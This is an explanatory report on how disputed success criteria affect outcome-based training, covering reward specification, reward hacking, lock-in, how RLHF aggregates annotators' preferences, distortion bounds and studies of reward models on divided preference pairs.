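# Disputed success criteria and the failures of outcome-based training

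## What is a contested success criterion?

Outcome-based training means improving a system by rewarding the results it achieves, not the steps it takes. In artificial intelligence, a program produces an output, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the program is usually very good at earning high scores. Institutions use a slower version of this process on people, for instance when a school district ties teachers' jobs to their pupils' test results.

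Before outcome-based training can start, someone has to decide what counts as a good result. That standard is the success criterion. People agree on it for some tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof, which must be valid. The criterion is contested when informed people want different results even after discussing it, as they do for an answer to a political question or a year of schooling. Does outcome-based training go wrong more often when the criterion is contested, and does it fix one party's answer in place more firmly?

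### From a goal to a reward

Suppose a school uses a program to plan its canteen menus. The school wants good lunches, but an algorithm can only work with a number, so the school needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It chooses the weight of the food left on the trays. Choosing the quantity that training will raise (or, here, lower) is called reward specification. Each week the program proposes a menu, the school weighs the leftovers, and the program earns a higher reward when they weigh less.

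Before long the canteen serves soup every day, because pupils who don't want it pour it down the sink on their way to the rack and leave almost nothing to weigh. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what people meant it to stand for. The pupils are hungry, the school has paid for wasted food, and no one defends the result.

The school puts a strainer in the sink, and the program drifts to chips and pizza. The trays come back clean, this time because the pupils have eaten the food. Parents could disagree about whether this is also reward hacking. One who thinks a good lunch is one that children enjoy and finish will say the program has done its job, but one who thinks lunch should form healthy habits will call it as bad as the soup. Reward hacking is defined by what people meant the reward to stand for, and these two parents meant different things. When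 people dispute the goal, they cannot count cases of reward hacking without taking a side in that dispute.

Lock-in happens when a value, belief or measure becomes dominant and hard to revise even though there is reason to revise it. After three years of serving chips, the canteen owns fryers, has lost the cook who was good with vegetables, and has a long record of tray weights but of nothing else. All of this makes it harder for a new head teacher to change the menu. Lock-in can happen even if the original choice was not bad.

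### When informed people go on disagreeing

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes are endless because respectable arguments sustain them and no argument can settle them, not because people are muddled or stubborn. His main illustration is an invented sport, something like skittles. One team cultivates speed, another direction, and others swerve or spin. The sport has no points, judges or end of season. The team that plays best is "the champions", and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. They are still arguing about the same game, because every team modelled its style on the same admired original team and differs only in how it weighted that team's strengths.

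Gallie drew seven conditions from the example. The concept must praise an achievement that has several parts but is valued as a whole. People must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity, and changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as the achievement in unpredictable ways. Users must also know that others contest their use of the concept, and have some grasp of the others' criteria. The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, where people use one word for two unrelated things. The rivals must all acknowledge a common exemplar, and their competition must plausibly sustain or improve the exemplar's achievement. One of Gallie's real cases was democracy, which can mean chiefly the majority's power to choose and remove governments, every citizen's equal chance of reaching political leadership, or continuous participation in political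 life. Advocates of each meaning appeal to the same long tradition of revolt against inequality.

In training, a reward is a quantitative system for awarding Gallie's championship. Gallie remarked that such a system would be difficult, if not impossible, to work, since no general principle decides between the team that has advanced fast bowling and the team that has advanced straight bowling. His condition about changing circumstances is also a problem for anyone who fixes a reward in advance. And if competition between rival views keeps the achievement healthy, a mechanism that ends the competition may do harm even when the winning view has a decent case. That last step is weaker than it looks, because Gallie heavily hedged the claim that competition is beneficial. He asked whether the contest over democracy might simply fan existing conflicts.

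Few success criteria would meet all seven of Gallie's conditions. This report uses a broader sense, in which a success criterion is contested to the extent that informed people disagree about the criterion itself, leaving aside disagreements due to mistakes or carelessness. This sense includes plain conflicts of interest, which Gallie kept separate from essentially contested concepts.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into computing. They borrowed the social sciences' distinction between a construct and the procedure that produces a number for it. A construct is something one wants to know but cannot observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Construct validity is the degree to which the number measures what it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, from whether the scores look plausible to the consequences of using them.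 Contestedness falls under one of these, content validity, which is whether a measure covers the whole substance of the construct. If people understand a construct in conflicting ways, one measure is unlikely to cover it. Some schools of measurement therefore insist that people agree on a single understanding before measuring anything. Jacobs and Wallach prefer to require only that whoever builds the measure state which understanding it serves.

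People who agree on what a construct means may still disagree about how to measure it, which is a dispute about measurement. If they disagree about which meaning to measure, the dispute is about values, even when both sides argue with equations. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, was of the second kind. Critics called the score unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because a high-risk rating carried the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Later papers proved that a score like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ, so better data would not have settled the dispute.

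The parties there disagreed about fairness, though, not risk. Jacobs and Wallach describe most of the constructs in their examples, including teacher effectiveness and risk of reoffending, as relatively uncontested. On their reading, much of the damage in schools and courts came from poor proxies for goals that most people share, even though these are the obvious places to look for damage done by disputed goals. Anyone who wants to use such cases as evidence about disagreement therefore has to show that the goal itself was disputed. Teaching may be such a case, since whether an effective teacher is one who raises test scores or one who leaves pupils curious looks like a real dispute about ends.

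### Four kinds of dispute

The parents may all want "healthy" canteen lunches but disagree about what the word means. One may mean low in sugar and fat, while another means unprocessed. People can sometimes settle such a disagreement by using a separate word and measure for each meaning. The COMPAS argument wasn't settled this way, presumably because neither side was willing to give up the word "fair".

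The parties can also agree on every aim but disagree about the weights. Everyone wants lunches that are tasty, nourishing and cheap, but they disagree about how much taste to give up for more fibre. Gallie's bowlers have this kind of dispute. A program that maximises a single reward must trade the aims off at some rate, so the reward always implies a set of weights, even if nobody wrote them down. Compromise is at least possible here, because each party cares somewhat about the others' aims.

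A dispute over whose interests count is harder to bargain over, because people have to agree on whose interests to weigh before they can bargain over the weights. They may disagree about whether the menu should take into account the interests of the taxpayers who fund the canteen, the kitchen staff, or the animals. A menu that pleases every parent the school surveyed can still be bad for people nobody thought to survey.

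The last kind of dispute can arise within one person. A pupil taps "chips" on the ordering screen four days out of five, but writes on a questionnaire that she wants the canteen to help her eat better. Neither is obviously a mistake. A reward based on her taps would train the program to behave differently from one based on her questionnaire, and there is no second party to negotiate with. Social media companies face this problem on a very large scale when what people click differs from what they say they want to see.

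### Troubles that resemble disagreement

Measurability is how easily and reliably one can check whether a result meets a given criterion. It is separate from whether people accept the criterion. Cost per meal and grams of sugar are both easy to measure, but parents can disagree for years over which should determine the school menu. Conversely, every parent would like the pupils to have healthy hearts at seventy, but no one can check that for decades. Tasks with disputed goals are often hard to measure too, so people easily mistake evidence about one property for evidence about the other.

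Noise is different again. Jacobs and Wallach explain it with a ruler. Each reading of a person's height equals the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the ruler has no systematic bias, the errors cancel and the average of many readings converges on h. Real measures can be far noisier than a ruler. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a value-added model. Such a model estimates a teacher's contribution from changes in pupils' test scores. His score could have changed this much even if everyone's idea of good teaching stayed the same. Averaging does not remove disagreement, however. If 60 per cent of parents would give the fish curry 9 out of 10 and the other 40 per cent would give it 2, collecting more ratings gives a more precise estimate of the average, 6.2, but no parent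 would give the curry that rating.

People may also agree on what they want but not know how to get it. In *Social Learning* (1976), a paper on policy research, Friedmann and Abonyi reproduce a two-way table that separates this ignorance of causes from conflict over goals. They credit the table to a 1959 chapter by J. D. Thompson and A. Tuden on how organisations make decisions. The canteen example can illustrate each cell.

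| | People agree on the goal | People disagree on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **They know, at least roughly, what causes what** | Preventing food poisoning: everyone wants it, and cooks know the safe temperatures | Serving meat: the school can work out the cost and the emissions, and parents still differ over whether to serve it |
| **They do not know what causes what** | Keeping pupils alert after lunch: everyone wants it, and nobody is sure which food does it | Teaching a good attitude to food: families differ over what that is, and nobody knows how a canteen would bring it about |

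*Coordination Technology for Active Support Networks* (2017) uses a very similar grid and gives each cell its own remedy. People who clash only over preferences need negotiation, people who clash only over beliefs need argument, and people who clash over both need deliberation. Where neither clashes much, coordination is enough. The paper warns that people who clash over both often cannot tell whether their conflict comes from goals or from beliefs, and that some have an incentive to misrepresent which it is. An outsider who sorts cases into "disputed" and "agreed" will have the same difficulty. The classification may also need to change, since, as Friedmann and Abonyi observe, a problem that looked well defined at first may turn out not to be.

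Ignorance of causes can produce bad proxies even when everyone agrees on the goal. Thompson's later book *Organizations in Action* (1967) proposes that organisations look for extrinsic measures of their fitness when they believe their knowledge of cause and effect is incomplete (one of many propositions listed in Nickols's *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, 2019). For example, a canteen that cannot tell which lunches keep pupils alert may start reporting how many items of "brain food" it served, which is a poor measure of whether the lunches work.

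People seem to use a measure differently when they disagree about goals. *Accounting, Decisions and Promises* (Mouritsen and Kreiner, 2016) restates a 1980 argument by Burchell and colleagues that accounting figures supply answers only when people share goals and know the causes, and that people who do not share goals use the figures as ammunition. In the canteen, the pro-chips parents bring the tray weights to the governors' meeting to support their case.

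### Two claims, and what "worse" can mean

The first claim to test is that a disputed success criterion leads to worse rewards than an agreed criterion that is just as easy to measure. The second is that training on a disputed criterion produces more lock-in. Either could be true without the other. For example, a school may adopt a very bad reward and replace it within a week, or adopt a tolerable one that nobody can change. Both claims are causal, so evidence that disputed tasks go badly is not enough if the cause is something that merely accompanies the dispute.

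The first claim seems to undermine itself. If the parties accept no common criterion, by what standard is the reward worse? Anyone who calls the chips menu a failure has apparently sided with the health party. The word "failure" can be used in three ways that beg the question less.

A reward is worse by every party's standard when another available reward would have served each party better by its own standard. In the week of the soup, almost any other menu would have done so. Economists call the soup Pareto-inferior. An observer can apply this test without taking sides, and for that reason few rewards fail it. The chips menu passes because some parents like the chips.

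A reward can also be worse on average, across everyone it affects. This test covers more cases, but it requires putting different people's satisfaction on a common scale and choosing how to combine the numbers. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares two ways to combine them: the utilitarian sum, which adds each side's benefit, and the Nash product, which multiplies them. Suppose one menu is worth 10 to the first group of parents and 1 to the second, while another is worth 5 to each. The first menu has the higher sum, 11 to 10, but the second has the higher product, 25 to 10. The study gave such choices to people and language models. It treats high agreement with both rules, in cases where they pick the same option, as a sign that they capture what people mean by a "best compromise". When the rules pick different options, judging a reward "worse on average" involves a moral choice between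 them, so anyone who makes that judgment should say which rule they used.

Finally, a reward can be worse for an identifiable group, whatever its effect on the average. Jacobs and Wallach recount a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of models that American health systems use to pick patients for extra-care programmes. The models were meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care as a proxy for need. But Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs, which Jacobs and Wallach attribute to structural racism and unequal access to care. Only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. The harm is plain, but this is not a clear case of a disputed goal, because the models' users had stated clearly whom they meant to help. Harm to a group can therefore show that a reward is bad without showing that disagreement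 about the goal made it bad.

Lock-in raises the same puzzle, since it involves a measure that persists when there is reason to revise it, and the parties may dispute those reasons too. The same three tests apply to what persists. Gallie worried that people who come to see a concept as essentially contested might give up hope of persuading their opponents and make "a ruthless decision to cut the cackle". He set the worry aside because it was only a possible causal consequence, with no logical bearing on his analysis. Claims about lock-in, however, concern causal consequences, and Gallie's worry suggests a motive for lock-in, since a party that has given up on persuasion may find it easier to gain control of the reward.

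## Why might disagreement produce a bad reward?

A developer who does not want to choose between rival goals can ask people which results they prefer and train on their answers. Companies that build chatbots do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training needs a single score for each response, so RLHF has to combine the answers by some rule, even though it seems neutral because everyone who is asked has a say. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. The rule it follows can favour a response that leaves people less satisfied on average than another would.

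### From many comparisons to one score

RLHF starts from a reference model, a language model that can already answer prompts. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, and annotators mark the one they prefer in each pair. The developer pools these choices without keeping track of who made them, and uses them to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model.

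Fitting the scores requires an assumption about how they relate to choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response whose score is 1 higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose score is 3 higher wins 95 per cent. The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

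The formula describes one person who sometimes chooses inconsistently, or a crowd who all share that person's tastes. Under this assumption, if two annotators disagree, one of them has made a mistake. Suppose instead that half the annotators nearly always prefer A and the other half nearly always prefer B. Each response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal and describe someone with no preference, unlike any of the annotators. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person whom the scores describe a "mythical user".

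In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the fitted scores, and so this mythical user, rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others in the pool. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the response that won more comparisons must get the higher score. At the best fit, the share of comparisons that the reward model predicts a response will win equals the share it actually won, because otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. The predicted share rises with the score, so the response that won more must have the higher score. The key equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results,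 and Siththaranjan and colleagues extended the result to RLHF with annotators who differ. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models are less flexible, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple ones can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about that pair.

A Borda count depends on how often a response wins, not on how much the win matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the others, the information may determine whether they can afford college. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, although mentioning it would do more good on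 average.

### How a lukewarm majority can win

Suppose users rate two responses from 0 to 1. Sixty per cent of them rate A 0.55 and B 0.45, while the other 40 per cent rate A 0 and B 1. Average satisfaction is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.33 with A, and 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.67 with B. Each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using that user's own ratings and a sharpness parameter β:

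P(user picks A) = σ(β × [user's rating of A − user's rating of B])

When β is low, users often pick the response they like less. When it is high, they rarely do.

| | β = 5 (noisy choices) | β = 20 (sharp choices) |
|---|---|---|
| **How often the majority picks A** | 62% | 88% |
| **How often the minority picks A** | under 1% | almost never |
| **How often A wins overall** | 38% | 53% |
| **Response that training favours** | B | A |

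At a sharpness of 5, the majority chooses almost at random because its members barely care, and B wins easily. At 20, the majority reliably picks A. The minority was already picking B almost every time, so its choices can't shift much further to offset this, and training favours A, which satisfies people half as well as B. The switch from B to A happens at a sharpness of about 16.

Noisier choices give a better result because σ is almost a straight line near its middle, so how often a user picks A is a fair measure of how much more the user likes it. Averaging such choices is nearly the same as averaging ratings. Far from the middle, the curve is flat, so a user with a strong preference for A picks it hardly more often than a user with a moderate one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that when choices are perfectly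 reliable, comparisons no longer reveal how intense a user's preferences are.

Training can magnify a narrow win rate such as 53 per cent. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by exp(κ × [r(A) − r(B)]), where κ is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. The fitted reward gap in this example is only 0.114, but with κ at 40, a model that had produced A and B equally often would produce A about 99 per cent of the time.

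The reversal is impossible if all users share the same ratings. Everyone then picks A with probability σ(β × [rating of A − rating of B]), which is above one half exactly when A has the higher rating, whatever the sharpness. If every user rated A 0.33 and B 0.67, A would win about 15 per cent of comparisons at a sharpness of 5 and about 0.1 per cent at 20. With noisier choices, the developer would need more comparisons, but the order could not change. The same is true with more than two responses, since the higher-rated of any two would also win more often against every other response.

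Disagreement does not always cause a reversal. If the minority in the example preferred B only as mildly as the majority prefers A, A would have both more wins and the higher average rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild technical condition, the fitted order matches the order of average ratings when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution. Random slips can easily meet these requirements, but factions tend not to, because someone who likes A more than average is likely to like B less than average.

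A is worse than B by average satisfaction, but 60 per cent of users prefer A, and a believer in majority rule could defend it. B also has the higher Nash product, because the minority gets nothing from A. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends the average as the target for reward models because it follows from widely accepted axioms. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economist John Harsanyi, which leads to a weighted sum of people's satisfaction but leaves the weights open. The case for B is also weaker if the minority's scores of 0 and 1 are exaggerated.

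The outcome also depends on which other responses are in the pool. With two responses, a Borda count is just a majority vote. Suppose the pool also contains a response C, which the majority rates 0.2 and the minority 0.5, and the sharpness stays at 20. B beats C almost every time, because both groups prefer it. A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, because the minority likes A least of all. B's average win rate is now 73 per cent against 56 per cent for A, so training favours B, although nobody's ratings of A or B have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrower, stronger support, which critics say favours bland answers. They also report that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores, a practical concern because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer.

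Rival groups can exploit this. If members of the majority always mark C above B, even though they rate B higher, B's average win rate drops to 44 per cent and A ranks first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda counting gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Annotators who all wanted the same result would have no such reason.

### How much satisfaction can disagreement cost?

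Gölz and colleagues use a quantity called distortion to measure how bad the result can get. It is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a training method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the two-group example, the ratio is 0.67/0.33, or about 2, when training settles on A.

They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

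D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible responses, however many users take part. This bound is close to 1 when β is small and grows like β/2 when it is large. To suggest a realistic value, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1 per cent of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and the bound about 2.34.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons carry no information about which response is special. At a sharpness of 4.6, 2.3 per cent of users rate one special response 1 and every other response 0, while the rest rate the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The strong preferences of the few cancel out the weak preferences of the many, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way and a method can only guess which response is special. Yet the special response gives an average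 satisfaction of 0.023, and the others 0.010. Distortion needs careful reading because it is a ratio, which here is 2.34 even though the loss is little more than one hundredth of the rating scale.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback matches the bound exactly. It uses no scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. The mix with the highest average satisfaction is one of those permitted mixes, so the trained model must at least tie with it. This limits how far the trained model's average satisfaction can fall below the highest.

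RLHF does worse than Nash learning. If training can move any distance from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, the sharpness of choices, when β is very large. It is never more than D(β) squared, which is 5.5 when β is 4.6. In practice developers limit that distance, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning's still grows linearly.

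Their example has three responses, X, Y and Z. A large majority rates X at 1/β, Y at 0 and Z at 1. A tiny minority rates Y at 1 and the other two at 0. The comparison data contain Z far more often than X or Y, so the scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on comparisons with Z. Both nearly always lose, but the minority's votes give Y a few more wins, so Y ends up with a higher score than X. The reference model hardly ever produces Z, and the limit on drift stops training from changing that. That leaves X and Y, and training favors Y even though the large majority prefers X.

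The damage in this example depends heavily on the sharpness, β. At a sharpness of 10, a minority of 3 users in 10,000 is enough to produce a bad reward, and average satisfaction is 0.0003 when it could have been 0.1. But a sharpness of 10 means users pick a worthless response over a perfect one only about once in 22,000 comparisons. At a sharpness of 4.6, the same construction lowers average satisfaction by a factor of about five.

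In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model, and is not inherent to RLHF. They measure the mismatch with B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the data to its frequency in the reference model's output. In a representative case, they find that distortion grows in proportion to β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because B is a logarithm, it is only about 14 even if some response is a million times more common in the data than in the model's output. When the comparisons are sampled from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. A summary of the paper for general readers describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the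 mismatch is extreme.

The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and do not contradict each other. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch between the data and the reference model, and they left open what happens when there is none. Oko and colleagues answer that question. They also assume that the developer clips the reward (caps how extreme a score can be), whereas Gölz and colleagues analyse the scores as fitted. Which result better describes a real system depends mainly on where the system's comparisons come from. A developer whose annotators compare the reference model's outputs is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses comparisons of another model's outputs may not be.

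The reply does not remove the bound D(β), which applies to every method. Brodkey and colleagues connect the remaining loss to disagreement more directly. They compare the satisfaction people would get if each received their own favourite response with the most they could get from one shared mix of responses. For a method like Nash learning, the loss is at most (D(β) − 1) times the gap between the two, apart from sampling error. If everyone has the same favourite and the training method can choose it, there is no gap, and so no loss beyond sampling error.

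They also measured the loss on real tastes, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have given 1.28 times the satisfaction that Nash learning did. A method that could serve different groups differently reduced this ratio to 1.08. These losses are much smaller than the worst cases, but people may well disagree more intensely about politics or religion than about coffee.

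### Harm without disagreement

A reward can also fail when there is no disagreement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider one person with a settled goal, who cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The reward includes only some of these attributes because a complete list would be too hard to write. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

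Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four amounts. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the amounts' squares at 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit of each of these and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for an overall value of 16. Training may at first raise the overall value, which reaches its maximum of 20 with 5 units of everything. But the reward can keep rising after that. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, training ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two. The overall value is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

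Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if training settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. They also identify conditions under which any incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's satisfaction below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Economists have a related model in which workers shift effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones.

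So disagreement is not necessary for failure. An agreed goal with parts that are hard to measure faces the same danger.

Disagreement could still make omissions harder to repair. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can avoid the harm by making the system leave unchanged any attributes the reward omits, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The person can also keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. This second remedy relies on one person having one set of priorities. People who disagree would first have to settle whose priorities to use, and might have to do so again at every revision.

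## Do reward models do worse where people disagree?

In the idealised theory, a reward model gives two responses equal scores when people are evenly split between them. Real reward models learn from a handful of labels per pair and have to predict how people would judge responses that nobody has labelled. Researchers have to measure disagreement before they can test whether the scores reflect it and whether the scores are less accurate where people disagree.

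### Telling disagreement from noise

Two annotators who tossed coins would agree on half of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It uses the share of items on which two annotators agree, p_o, and the share on which they would agree by chance, p_e, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses and agree on 70. If each picks the first response 50 times, they would agree on 50 pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each picks the first response 70 times, the chance rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa falls to 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. When the labels form a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale.

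Entropy describes how a whole group's answers spread over the options. If pᵢ is the share of raters who choose option i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When all 25 members of a group pick the same response, the entropy is 0. A 20–5 split gives 0.72 and a 13–12 split gives almost 1, the maximum for two options. On a five-point scale the maximum is 2.32, reached when every score gets the same number of votes. Entropy ignores the distance between options, so if half the raters give a response 3 and half give it 4, the entropy is the same as if they had split evenly between 1 and 5.

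A low kappa or a high entropy can come from careless raters as easily as from real differences in taste. One way to tell these apart is to ask the same people again once they have had time to forget their first answers. Suppose annotators repeat their own answer 90 per cent of the time, but two annotators agree only 60 per cent of the time. Two annotators with the same tastes who slipped now and then would also agree 90 per cent of the time, while two with opposite tastes would agree 10 per cent of the time. A rate of 60 per cent therefore implies that their tastes match on 62.5 per cent of pairs and differ on the other 37.5 per cent, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. This calculation assumes that both annotators slip equally often and independently.

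A related method is to let raters talk before they rate again. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used it to collect expert opinions of AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by a language model, from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The paper compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. They agreed 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards, both close to chance. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements that a researcher had both discussed and reported strong confidence in, where it was 68 per cent.

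The discussion transcripts suggest why. In 37 per cent of cases the cause was a misreading, a confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question, or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Only 21 per cent came from researchers weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is the one cause here that clearly makes the success criterion contested. A language model sorted the cases, so the percentages are rough, but they show that a low agreement rate among experts is a poor guide to how contested their criterion is. The researchers also had 90 minutes of rating and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little for a considered opinion.

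### Decisive scores on divided pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether reward models' outputs reflect disagreement among annotators. They used two collections of judgements on chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two scores gives their preference. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had a strong preference. This was true of 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

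They trained reward models on each collection and tested them on 500 other pairs. They also tested a language-model judge, a language model instructed to name the better response or declare a tie. Developers use such judges to evaluate chatbots and sometimes to reward them.

| | Annotators agree on a winner | Annotators agree on a tie | Annotators are divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bradley–Terry reward model, MultiPref:** predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
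| **Regression reward model, HelpSteer2:** gap between the two scores, in points | 1.57 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| **Language-model judge, MultiPref:** how often it names a winner | 73% | 43% | 74% |
| **Language-model judge, HelpSteer2:** how often it names a winner | 65% | 52% | 57% |

On MultiPref, neither the reward model nor the judge treated divided pairs differently from agreed ones. The HelpSteer2 results are less clear-cut, since the two figures for divided pairs lie roughly midway between those for ties and agreed winners. Both figures rise, to 1.34 points and 65 per cent, for pairs where annotators had strong preferences in both directions.

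A further test used the gap between a pair's two scores to pick out the strongly divided pairs. If the scores reflected disagreement, a divided pair would usually have a smaller gap than an agreed one. With standard reward models, the divided pair had the smaller gap in only 44 to 49 per cent of comparisons, slightly less often than chance. Reward models that predict a spread of opinion did better.

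In theory, an even split among people produces no gap between two answers' scores, but real scores differ greatly from this. One possible reason is that both reward models in the table learned from labels that merge the annotators' answers into one, which is standard practice. Merging by majority vote exaggerates support for the winner. If 60 per cent of people prefer longer answers and the developer records only the majority verdict of five annotators, the longer answer wins 68 per cent of the time. With 25 annotators, it would win 85 per cent of the time. Training on every annotator's label made the MultiPref model less decisive, lowering its average prediction for agreed winners from 0.79 to 0.67, but the model became no better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

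The choice of pairs may also contribute. In every divided pair, at least one annotator had a strong preference, while in pairs where annotators agreed, they may all have preferred the winner only slightly. Responses that people feel strongly about probably differ a lot from each other. In one MultiPref pair, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other 53. A reward model that favours length will give two such responses very different scores, whatever people think of them.

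Length was the most common source of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of divided pairs by hand and found that length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref disputes and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 ones. Formatting played a part in 20 and 32 per cent, and an unclear prompt in 20 and 22 per cent. A dispute could have several causes, and the three authors who classified the same pairs agreed on them with a kappa of just under 0.6. A clarifying question could settle the disputes caused by unclear prompts, so those prompts do not make a criterion contested. People do differ about length and format, but getting a longer answer than they wanted does them little harm. Most of this evidence is therefore about taste and may not carry over to disputes about values.

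Refusals are the main exception. In MultiPref, 16 per cent of the disputes involved a refusal on safety grounds. For example, annotators disagreed about whether the chatbot should answer a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Zhang and colleagues examined divided pairs in which one response complied with a risky request and the other refused. The language-model judge favoured compliance in 68 per cent of these pairs and refusal in 18 per cent. They also read the 50 prompts that one of their reward models rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Disputes over whether to comply affected 21 of those prompts, and the benchmark's judge scored the complying response higher every time.

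A developer who used these judges as a reward would be training a chatbot to favour compliance. People who want more cautious chatbots would call the reward worse, but people who want more compliant ones would not, so it would harm one identifiable group at most. The judges are also biased, but disagreement among annotators did not necessarily cause the bias, because the same judges might favour compliance just as strongly when nobody objects to it.

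### Do the scores also become less accurate?

A large gap between two scores doesn't show whether people prefer the higher-scoring response. In *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper mainly about the sameness of model outputs, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared scores with people's average judgements. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they had 25 people rate each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses. This produced 31,250 judgements, with far more per item than in most preference datasets. The scores came from six reward models, four language-model judges and 56 ordinary language models, whose "score" for a response was how predictable its wording was to the model.

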